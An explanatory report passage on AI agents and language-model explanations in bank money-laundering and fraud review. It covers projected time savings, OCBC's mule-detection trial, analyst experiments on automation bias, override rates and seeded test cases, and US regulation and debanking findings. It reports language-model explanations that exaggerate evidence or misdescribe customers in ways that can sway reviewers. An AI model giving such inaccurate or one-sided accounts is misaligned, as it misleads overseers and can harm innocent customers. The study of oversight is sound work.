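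Amalgamated has not published its current review times, so the table applies its percentages to an invented 20-minute review and to the software vendor Sanction Scanner's rough estimates from the first section.

| Review | Time now | Projected cut | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level, invented example | 20 minutes | 90% | 2 minutes |
| First-level, vendor's estimate | 5 to 10 minutes | 90% | 30 to 60 seconds |
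| Second-level, vendor's estimate | 2 to 8 hours | 98% | about 2 to 10 minutes |

According to FIS, investigations are slow because the evidence is scattered across systems, not because analysts lack judgment. If the agent collects the evidence, analysts can spend a short time on the part that needs a person and keep the long hours for complex cases. But some of the time removed may have been time analysts used to think. A person can read a one-page summary in two minutes but can hardly check it against the records in that time.

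Figures that FIS itself cites cast some doubt on the favourable reading. FIS cites an estimate by AnChain.AI, another software company, that analysts spend 40 to 60% of investigation time assembling data before starting the analysis. At the upper end, an agent that assembled all the data instantly would cut a 20-minute review to 8 minutes. To get down to 2, the bank would also have to remove three-quarters of the time spent reading, thinking and writing up. For second-level cases, by the same calculation, it would have to remove 95% of that time.

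Some of that time is typing, which an agent can take over with less risk. Amalgamated's analysts may also spend longer collecting data than the estimate suggests. But an agent could save 98% of the time without reducing the time analysts spend on judgment only if judgment already took up no more than 2% of an investigation.

Other banks report smaller savings. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported in June that FNBO, an Omaha bank, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The consultancy McKinsey claimed in October that agents could reduce human effort in these investigations by 30 to 50%, and that it had seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40% (The Tribune, *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*). Savings of 40 or 50% are about what one would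 expect if agents collected the information and left the judgment to people. The match may be a coincidence, since all these figures come from companies with an interest in the technology, and the companies may count time differently.

McKinsey also claimed that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. A checklist helps find a missing identity document, but it is less useful for finding the branch note about the second café, because nobody knew to list it. McKinsey suggests devoting 30 to 50% of a network of agents to quality assurance and making decisions traceable. Checking on that scale should catch some errors, but agents that search the same records will miss the same note. McKinsey also wants people to assess the findings and fill gaps, which takes time that a bank may already have counted as saved.

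### Measuring whether judgment survives

A bank could test whether the agent saves only clerical work or also weakens the review by giving analysts cases with known answers. Half the analysts would receive the raw records and half the agent's summary. Some summaries would omit a decisive fact, and others would contain an error. The bank would time the collecting of information separately from the reading. If the agent saves only clerical work, both groups should reach the right answer about equally often. If analysts with summaries miss more of the planted problems, the bank has lost some of the review. The cases would need to include innocent customers as well as launderers, because a summary can make an innocent customer look guilty or a launderer look innocent.

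The bank can also run a cheaper check on real cases. It can record how often analysts open the linked records before they confirm, and have colleagues reinvestigate a random sample of finished cases without seeing the summary. Disagreements would identify cases to examine further, though they would not prove which side was right.

The override rate, the share of an agent's recommendations that analysts reverse, is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations and analysts reverse 100 of them, a rate of 1%. The agent may have made 100 errors, all of which the analysts caught, or it may have made 500, of which they caught 100 and accepted 400. The bank cannot tell which without independently checking the recommendations that analysts accepted.

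### A month of machine-written explanations at OCBC

The best-documented trial of machine-written explanations in this setting comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the bank, describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The system is simpler than an agent because it does not choose which records to fetch.

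A classifier sorts cases into mules and others, using 280 facts about each customer, such as the number of open accounts and the ratio of money coming in to money going out. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100. For each alert, SHAP, mentioned in the last section, identifies the ten facts that moved the score most. A language model turns these into a short explanation, which an analyst reads before deciding.

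OCBC ran the whole system in production for one month with three full-time analysts. They confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the bank's older rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and about 33 unconfirmed alerts instead of 82. The totals are rough, since the researchers also describe analysts reviewing 100 cases a week over four weeks. In feedback sessions, the analysts said the system's explanations reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and helped them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible.

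This is an impressive result for the classifier, which selects the alerts. It provides little evidence about whether the explanations help, because OCBC did not compare analysts who read them with analysts who did not. The explanations could even have inflated the result, because an alert counted as useful if an analyst confirmed it after reading a text arguing that the customer was suspicious. A persuasive text would raise the rate whether or not the customer was a mule. Zhang and colleagues warn that the explanations may influence analysts' judgment.

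They also did not time the reviews or count how many customers confirmed as mules later proved innocent. They estimate from past data that the classifier catches about 82% of mules, but that estimate covers only cases that somebody had already reviewed. Part of the training data came from police orders to seize funds, so the bank could in principle have checked some of the analysts' conclusions against later orders.

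The researchers examined the explanations separately, on 20 alerts about confirmed mules. Evaluators rated explanations from three language models without knowing which model had written each one. The model that OCBC chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness, meaning coverage of the signals an analyst would expect to see. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating a fact's influence on the risk score, occasionally tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The sample contained no innocent customers, so it cannot show how convincing a case the model would make against one. This is a real concern because the instructions call for suspicious patterns or "red flags that explain why the case has its current risk score", and not for innocent explanations.

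In one published example, the language model wrote that the "entity" had existed for over 32 years and held five accounts, which together with a recent surge in activity could indicate the use of established accounts for illicit purposes. The most influential fact in the classifier is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the text may have described a 32-year-old person as a long-established business and then treated the age of the business as suspicious. The analyst confirmed the alert, perhaps rightly, since the surge in activity was a reason to look, but it is unclear from the confirmation whether the analyst noticed the odd description.

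OCBC limits the risk by telling the model to cite only the evidence supplied and by having experts review its texts periodically. OCBC also does not treat these texts as independent grounds for acting against a customer. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers accept that plausible statements that subtly misrepresent the evidence will still get through.

### What US regulators expect

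The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026, recommends that US banks subject their models to "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to force changes. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and validating purchased models even if the vendor withholds the code. A bank applying this advice to an agent like FIS's would have to do more than collect analysts' confirmations.

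But the guidance does not cover such agents. A footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, including language models, as too new and fast-changing. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rules, because they are not statistical models. If an American bank used a system like OCBC's, the guidance would apply to the classifier but not to the language model that explains its results to analysts. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

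The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new name for AI. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, but not state-chartered banks. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers of risk. The lowest is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse a decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that decides alone would probably fall into a higher risk tier than one that waits for an analyst.

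Having an analyst may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, for uses with serious consequences, examiners may ask whether the people in charge have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. FIS's confirmation rule gives the analyst authority, but the analyst's information depends on what the agent fetched, and two minutes may be too little time to look further. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so its effect depends largely on how examiners use it.

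On 13 October, US authorities announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for breaching sanctions and laws against money laundering. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank adjusted its monitoring in 2021 to achieve "case load reduction", accepting that some suspicious activity reports would be lost, and for most of the period had no objective limit on missed cases. When it finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff.

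Faster investigations would give banks less reason to set alert thresholds too high. The invented bank of the first section had 10,790 alerts, which would take about 3,600 hours to review at 20 minutes each. Suppose it lowers its threshold and flags 90% of launderers instead of 80%, and 2% of innocent customers instead of 1%. It would then have 20,880 alerts, but reviewing them at 2 minutes each would take about 700 hours. If its reviewers are as accurate as before, they correctly uphold 90 more alerts about launderers and wrongly uphold about 500 more about innocent customers. Innocent customers then make up 55% of the upheld cases, up from 41%. If the shorter reviews make the reviewers less careful, that share will be higher.

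## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Some analysts at the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied thought its model's ratings influenced them, but nobody measured by how much. To measure this, researchers need cases whose right answer they know. These are easier to find in card fraud than in money laundering, because cardholders dispute payments they did not make, while usually nobody complains about a laundered payment.

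In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The retailer's model scored every payment, and the experiment used only those with middling scores, which the retailer normally sends to a person. The analysts saw only the transaction details for 200 payments, then the details and the score for another 200. For 900 more, they also saw an explanation listing the six facts that most affected the score. Three common methods, LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, each produced the explanations for 300 of these.

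| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

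The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the transaction details. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time. Analysts who saw the score did barely better than that, though it saved them 15 seconds per payment.

Chance may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Jesus and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08 for it, meaning that a drop at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. They counted p-values below 0.10 as significant, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but that improvement was not significant even by the looser standard. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice or boredom could have affected the results.

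On the 25 or so payments that all three analysts reviewed, their agreement fell to about the level of chance once they could see the score. If they had simply obeyed the score, they should have agreed with each other more often. This is too few payments to prove much, but the drop suggests that the analysts were not just copying the software.

### The same analysts in a more realistic test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts and gave them payments they had not seen before. Each condition had 500 payments, and 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate among those the retailer sends for review. The analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. To test whether any explanation would suffice, the researchers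 added lists of random facts and of irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Passed to a senior | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and a real explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 2.6–3.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |
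| Details, score and a random or irrelevant explanation | 81.2–82.7% | 29.9–38.7% | 9.5–10.0% | 1.2–1.6% | 56.3–62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy by almost six points. Nearly all of the gain came from approving legitimate payments that the analysts would otherwise have declined. They missed about half the fraud with or without the score. Real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and had much the same effect as the meaningless ones. The analysts caught less fraud when they had explanations, but Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between the real explanations and the score alone. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm from the explanations.

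Of the 28 seconds saved per payment, about 22 came from analysts referring fewer payments to a senior colleague, and only about 6 came from analysts working faster. The researchers added ten minutes for each referral, which averages about 35 seconds per payment without the score and 13 seconds with it. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how many of the avoided referrals would have been worth making.

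Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier experiment partly to its artificial share of fraud. Analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate payments may judge badly when half are fraudulent. The share of fraud also affects accuracy directly. If analysts in the first experiment had caught the same proportion of fraudulent payments and declined the same proportion of legitimate ones, but with fraud at 15%, they would have been right 77% of the time without the score, about the same as in the follow-up. With the score they would have been right 72% of the time, ten points below the follow-up. The different mix of cases explains why accuracy was generally higher in the second experiment, but not why the score lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Chance, practice and the option to refer a payment may all have contributed.

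The same calculation undermines the finding that analysts do best unaided. At a fraud rate of 15%, analysts in all three explanation conditions of the first experiment would have scored between 78% and 81%, higher than those who saw only the transaction details. In the follow-up, an analyst who approved every payment without reading it would have been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts in any condition.

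Because accuracy can be misleading, Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured lost revenue. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment and a wrongly declined payment as costing 0.8 times its value. By this measure, the score reduced losses from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible revenue, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure covers the retailer's losses, and a bank that drew up a similar one for account closures would have to decide whether to include the customer's.

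Both experiments are early, with three analysts and explanations that only listed facts, but one finding is still relevant to newer systems. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score, 24% with it, and 27 to 36% with a real explanation, although the explanations did not improve their decisions. Analysts at OCBC likewise told Zhang and colleagues that the machine-written texts gave them "clear guidance" and included warning signs they did not usually monitor. They may well be right, but their feeling better informed is only weak evidence that their decisions improved.

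### Help from language models

More recent experiments have tested written explanations, mostly on tasks far from bank compliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used a model's recommendations to help predict strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong recommendations.

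*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a less reassuring result from experiments in which human raters received different kinds of AI assistance. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment had about half the odds of answering correctly that unaided raters had. Raters who received assistance without the model's judgment also did slightly worse than unaided raters, but not significantly. A bank might therefore do better to show analysts the records an agent has found and withhold its recommendation, at least until they have formed a view, although they would then lose its help when the recommendation is right.

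The effect of an explanation may depend on how hard it is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests over-reliance by language models, also summarises earlier research on people. That research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An analyst can quickly check a statement that a customer received €9,000 from a named company, but not a statement that the bank has no business reason on file, as in the example of the second café.

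Developers of such agents do not always test them with the people who will use them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system for investigating card fraud that its developers tested on 500 investigations. They mainly assessed the evidence it recovered, its logical consistency and how much text it processed. Another study used a language model to classify possible money laundering and described the model's output as analyst-style logic, but reported no comparison with human analysts. The 2026 review recommends that evaluations also cover usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias.

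### Lenders and recruiters with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which a lender gave them 100 points, an investment turned these into 300, and they chose how much to pay back.

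The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on an interview questionnaire. Recruiters earned more if they chose someone who had done many sums, and bankers earned more if they chose someone who had repaid generously. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had.

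The professionals' decisions matched even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored them altogether. They followed the fair model no more often than the unfair one. Bankers without AI recovered 109 points for every 100 lent, no better than choosing at random, and those with AI did about as well. If they had always followed the recommendations, they would have recovered 120 points with the generic model and 115 with the fair one. These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers had trained them on the same 528 applicants, but the recommendations were still worth following.

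Although the professionals resisted the software most of the time, they still absorbed some of the unfair generic model's bias. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also tilted their choices against Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes their resistance as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and says the researchers did not observe automation bias.

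The professionals' reports of how much they had relied on the AI were not significantly related to how often they followed it, so a bank may learn little by asking its analysts whether a score influences them.

The experiment has some relevance to bank compliance because about 700 of the participants worked in banking and had money at stake, if only a few euros. But they were comparing two strangers using six facts, with no account history to investigate and no supervisor who might later ask for their reasons. They also had to choose one applicant from each pair, whereas an analyst can dismiss every alert in a morning. The 55% is therefore not a useful estimate of how often compliance analysts follow a score. The participants' failure to treat good and bad advice differently, even when warned which was which, is more likely to carry over, but this would need to be tested on compliance staff.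 The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes.

### What could strengthen automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when an analyst escalates an alert because the software rated it high, even though the file contains an innocent explanation. In errors of omission, they miss something because the software did not flag it, as can happen when an agent's summary leaves out a decisive record.

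The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts performing realistic tasks. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Compliance analysts are experts, so they may be less prone to it, but some may also have an incentive to finish quickly.

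Workload is one reason to expect more bias in a bank than in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The experiment did not test bank staff, but an analyst who agrees with a proposed dismissal may need only to confirm it, while one who disagrees has to build a case, and a long queue leaves less time for that. One of the analysts in the follow-up fraud experiment found it much less stressful than real reviewing because there were fewer transactions for the time available.

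The rarity of true cases could have a similar effect. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that the invented bank's model would dismiss concerned launderers. An analyst who checked these dismissals thoroughly would rarely find a mistake, and might reasonably start checking less thoroughly. Since banks seldom learn which dismissals were wrong, the analyst would seldom find out what they had missed. The two fraud experiments do not isolate this effect. The follow-up reduced the share of fraud from 50% to 15%, which is still not rare, and it changed several other things too.

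Analysts may also expect more blame for dismissing an alert about a launderer than for escalating one about an innocent customer. If an analyst dismisses an alert the software recommended escalating, and the customer turns out to be a launderer, the file will show who dismissed it. An innocent customer whose alert is escalated will probably never know. Analysts thus have a personal reason to accept recommendations to escalate. If they accept a recommendation to dismiss and it proves wrong, they can partly defend themselves by pointing to the software's advice.

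This differs from automation bias, because the analyst may privately think the software is wrong. Training analysts in the software's weaknesses could help those who trust it too much, but would not help those who disagree with it but are afraid to override it. The Safety Report notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability. In follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 recruiters and bank staff generally put their employer's view ahead of challenging its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The interviews did not test how blame affects reviewers' decisions.

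None of the experiments described here varied workload, rarity or blame among bank staff. For compliance analysts, all three links are therefore plausible inferences.

*Trusting the Tool* also mentions that having people decide before they see the recommendation has reduced over-reliance in other settings. A bank could ask analysts to record a provisional view of an alert before showing them the score. The analysts would lose some of the time the score was supposed to save, so a bank might reserve this for decisions that could end in an account closure.

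### Deciding who should review a case

In all of these experiments, a person reviews every case. Learning to defer is a method for choosing, case by case, whether the model or a particular reviewer should decide. Unlike a rule that sends people the cases the model is unsure about, it also takes into account how well each person would handle them.

For each alert, the system estimates the chance that the model, and each reviewer, would make either kind of mistake. It then calculates

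expected cost = (chance of dismissing a launderer × cost of that mistake) + (chance of upholding an alert against an innocent customer × cost of that mistake).

Suppose a reviewer, Anna, has a 1% chance of wrongly dismissing an alert about a shop, which would cost 100, and a 10% chance of wrongly upholding it, which would cost 10. Her expected cost is 0.01 × 100 + 0.10 × 10 = 2. The table gives invented costs for three alerts. Anna and her colleague Ben each have time to review one.

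| Alert | Model | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with large cash deposits | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Student passing on transfers | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Exporter paid in advance | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Anna is the best choice for the student, but the best overall arrangement gives her the shop, Ben the student and the model the exporter, for a total of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If Anna took the student, either Ben or the model would have to take the shop, and the total would be at least 11. When capacity is limited, a reviewer should take the case where replacing her would raise the total the most.

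Researchers need a record of many reviewers' decisions to develop such methods, but companies rarely publish one. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) offers a substitute, an artificial dataset on bank-account fraud that includes the decisions of 50 fraud analysts who differ in their biases and in the facts they rely on. It also includes limits on how many cases each analyst can take, and results for two assignment methods in 300 test scenarios.

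All 50 analysts are simulated, so the data can be used to test whether an assignment method works for a team whose strengths and weaknesses follow known patterns, but not whether real analysts have such patterns or keep them once software chooses their cases. A bank would have to estimate each employee's error rates on different kinds of alerts, and it usually doesn't know which alerts involved real money laundering. It would also have to put a number on the harm to an innocent customer. If it counted only its own losses, the system would use fewer reviewers where customers had most to lose.

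The gains from the method may also be smaller than expected. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the retailer's model had picked up the same signals as the analysts. When people and software make the same mistakes, assigning a case to one rather than the other makes little difference.

### What an override rate leaves out

Banks often have only the override rate at hand to judge whether their reviewers add anything, but the same rate can accompany very different results. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and reviewers override it 60 times, a rate of 6%. If 40 of those overrides are right, the reviewers correct 40 mistakes and introduce 20 new ones, leaving 80 mistakes instead of 100.

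| Overrides that are right | Overrides that are wrong | Mistakes remaining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 fewer |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 fewer |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 20 more |
| 6 (expected if chosen at random) | 54 | 148 | 48 more |

Reviewers reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of their overrides are right. A higher override rate is therefore not an improvement in itself, and a manager who set a target for it could get the result in the last row.

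Subtracting the 20 wrong overrides from the 40 correct ones, for a net gain of 20, assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose each correct override spared an innocent customer and each wrong one let a launderer go. The reviewers then did more good than harm only if missing a launderer is less than twice as bad as wronging a customer.

Re-examining all 60 overrides would reveal the wrong ones, but not the 60 mistakes that the reviewers accepted among the other 940 cases.

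### Seeding the queue

A better test is to seed the queue with cases whose right answer the bank already knows. The fraud experiments also used such cases, but the analysts knew they were in a study. Seeded cases arrive among the day's ordinary work, under the usual time pressure. Analysts should know that the bank does this, without being able to recognise the cases.

The bank could reuse files from old cases in which the customer was convicted or later cleared by documents, changing the names and dates. It would attach a wrong recommendation to some files and a right one to others. Both groups should include launderers and innocent customers. The main result is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. In the example above, that share would be 40%, which cannot be calculated from the 6% override rate.

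The test needs a fair number of cases. If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted mistakes, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%, but if they correct 8 of 20, it could be from about 20% to 60%. Reviewing 100 cases at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours of analysts' time.

Too many planted mistakes would change the behaviour the bank wants to measure, much as a sample with 50% fraud may have done in the first experiment. Adding 100 mistakes to 10,000 ordinary cases makes little difference if the software is already wrong in 10% of them. If it is wrong in only 1%, the same 100 nearly double the share of mistakes, and analysts may become more suspicious of the software. Spreading the test over a longer period reduces the problem.

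The system also has to withdraw each test case before anyone files a SAR or restricts an account because of it. Seeding works best for forms of laundering the bank already understands, because it knows the right answers in those cases. Reviewers could catch every planted mistake and still miss a scheme that neither they nor the test's writers had seen before.

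## The 2026 US review of account closures at nine large banks

On 14 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, a report on the nine largest national banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank, Wells Fargo and PNC. While the experiments above measured how well people corrected software's advice, this report describes failures in which people did look at the customers and their own judgment was part of what went wrong. According to the National Law Review, the OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints, hundreds of individual decisions and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, most of them from 2020 to 2025. The review covered how banks took on customers, expanded existing relationships, and restricted and closed accounts.

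The OCC undertook the review because of Executive Order 14331, which President Trump issued in August 2025 after claiming that banks discriminated against conservatives. The order told bank regulators to look for "politicized or unlawful debanking". According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking" Activities* (2026), this means restricting a customer's access to accounts, loans or other services, or worsening their terms, because of the customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business activity that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The definition therefore covers refused loans as well as closed accounts, and many of the policies that the OCC went on to criticise concerned loans.

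In its preliminary findings of December 2025, the OCC (2025) listed nine sectors that the banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023. A restriction could be a refusal or an extra round of review and approval. One bank singled out sectors under "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". Another restricted activities that were legal but contrary to its values. The October report names six categories: Arctic oil and gas, coal, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets. It does not name payday lending and debt collection, adult entertainment, or political committees and parties, which were on the December list. The OCC wrote that the six were not the only ones, so it did not withdraw the earlier findings. But the six are mainly industries that the political left tends to criticise.

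### About thirteen cases and no rate

Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The report's conclusions are more cautious. The OCC found that broad policies on reputation risk, the risk that a bank is harmed by whom it does business with, lacked clear standards and disadvantaged some customers. It did not assert that the banks had broken the law, and it acknowledged that it could not quantify the full extent of debanking or its cost to customers.

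The Cato Institute's *What the OCC’s Debanking Report Shows—and Leaves Unanswered* counts only about 13 cases of suspected political or religious debanking in the OCC's report. Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that the OCC gave few details of each case and published no explanation from the banks. It also cites a well-known case of alleged religious debanking involving a ministry that ran a debt-collection agency in Uganda.

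The ratio of 13 cases to 100,000 complaints, about one in 7,700, is not an estimate of how often debanking happens. The OCC said its list of cases was incomplete, and some may have come from the banks' own documents rather than from complaints. Customers who received a stock phrase about the bank's strategy could not know whether politics played a part, and others may have suspected politics when the reason was ordinary. To estimate a rate, the OCC would have needed a random sample of each bank's decisions and the real reason for each. Even then, finding no political closures in a sample of 300 could not rule out a rate of about 1%, by the same calculation used earlier for the 300 automatic dismissals.

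The OCC also depended on what the banks handed over, how they tracked such decisions, and whether staff had recorded their reasons at the time. A bank whose employees wrote frank notes will look worse in such a review than one with no notes. The OCC warned that the number of examples from a bank does not show how common the problem was there.

### WePay's word list

WePay, a now-defunct payment processor that JPMorgan acquired in 2017, provides the clearest example of software and staff working together. The fullest accounts come from two conservative outlets, PJ Media's *Bombshell Report Reveals How Major Banks Discriminated Against Conservatives* (2026) and The Western Journal's *Government Report Finds Major Banks Discriminated Against Christians, Conservatives During Biden Years* (2026). They quote internal records from the OCC's report, presumably the most striking.

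Screening software searched merchants' profiles, websites and transaction data for terms that included "MAGA", "Make America Great" and "America First". The bank added several of these after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A match flagged the merchant, and staff examined merchants, recorded reasons and closed accounts. They closed one Trump merchandise seller's account on the ground that the products promoted "hate, violence, or racial intolerance". They described another merchant as a seller of "conservative/republican t-shirts, hats, etc." and noted a "Biden-Illegitimate-Tshirt", a "The-Big-Lie-Sticker" and a "Trump-Won" flag. A third lost payment processing over an event organiser's social media posts, which called Black Lives Matter "Marxists" and Joe Biden and Anthony Fauci "the enemy". Employees judged that the posts incited hate.

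The word list determined which merchants came to the staff's attention, but it could not distinguish a slogan on a hat from a threat, or a supporter from a satirist. The people who added terms after the riot may have been worried about processing payments for violent groups, a legitimate concern. But tens of millions of Americans had voted for the candidate whose slogan was on the list, so almost all the merchants it matched would have had nothing to do with violence.

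People decided that a shirt or a flag broke a rule against hate and violence. "Trump-Won" is a false claim about an election, but it does not call for violence or express racial hatred. None of the three products in the second case contains any of the three reported terms. The list may have had other terms, or matched something else on the site. An employee may also have found the products by looking through the shop, in which case a more thorough human review produced more evidence against the merchant.

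An invented example shows how the word list and the staff can each cause a different kind of unfairness. Suppose a processor serves 1,000 shops that sell pro-Trump goods and 1,000 that sell anti-Trump goods, and 20 in each group break its rule against promoting hate. Its word list matches 80% of the pro-Trump shops, whether or not they break the rule, and none of the anti-Trump shops.

| | Pro-Trump shops | Anti-Trump shops |
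|---|---|---|
| All shops | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shops that break the rule | 20 | 20 |
| Shops the list flags | 800 | 0 |
| Closures if reviewers make no mistakes | 16 | 0 |
| Closures if reviewers also misjudge 5% of the lawful shops they see | about 55 | 0 |

If the reviewers made no mistakes, all 16 closed shops would have broken the rule, and an auditor reading their files would find nothing wrong. The result would still be unfair, because 20 equally guilty shops on the other side would keep their accounts only because nobody looked at them. The other closures, about 39, are false positives caused by the reviewers' errors. Better judgment would prevent those but would still leave 16 closures on one side and none on the other. To correct that imbalance, the processor would have to change the list or check some shops at random.

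It is unclear how one-sided WePay's actual list was, since the outlets that quoted it had reason to choose these terms. CBS News reports in *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* that the OCC also found that some banks had refused to do business with Democratic-leaning organisations.

### When the reviewer is part of the fault

PNC appears to have made the main part of one credit decision without screening software. PJ Media reports that the bank refused a successful media company a line of credit after staff responsible for environmental and social matters looked into its owners. One owner's foundation had funded Christian conservative groups, and another owner was a conservative commentator. The employee who recommended the refusal wrote that the owners had built public personas around "opinions very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values".

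Automation bias cannot explain this, because the employee had no machine recommendation to follow. Seeding the queue with wrong recommendations would not have caught the mistake, since the employee was applying what they took to be the bank's values. A second reviewer would help only if that person judged differently. In the invented example, if the processor closes a lawful shop's account only when two reviewers both misjudge it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful closure falls from 5% to 0.25%. About 2 lawful shops then lose their accounts instead of 39. If both reviewers hold the same mistaken view of what counts as hate, the number stays at 39 and the review costs twice as much. A second reviewer's approval may even make the decision harder to challenge.

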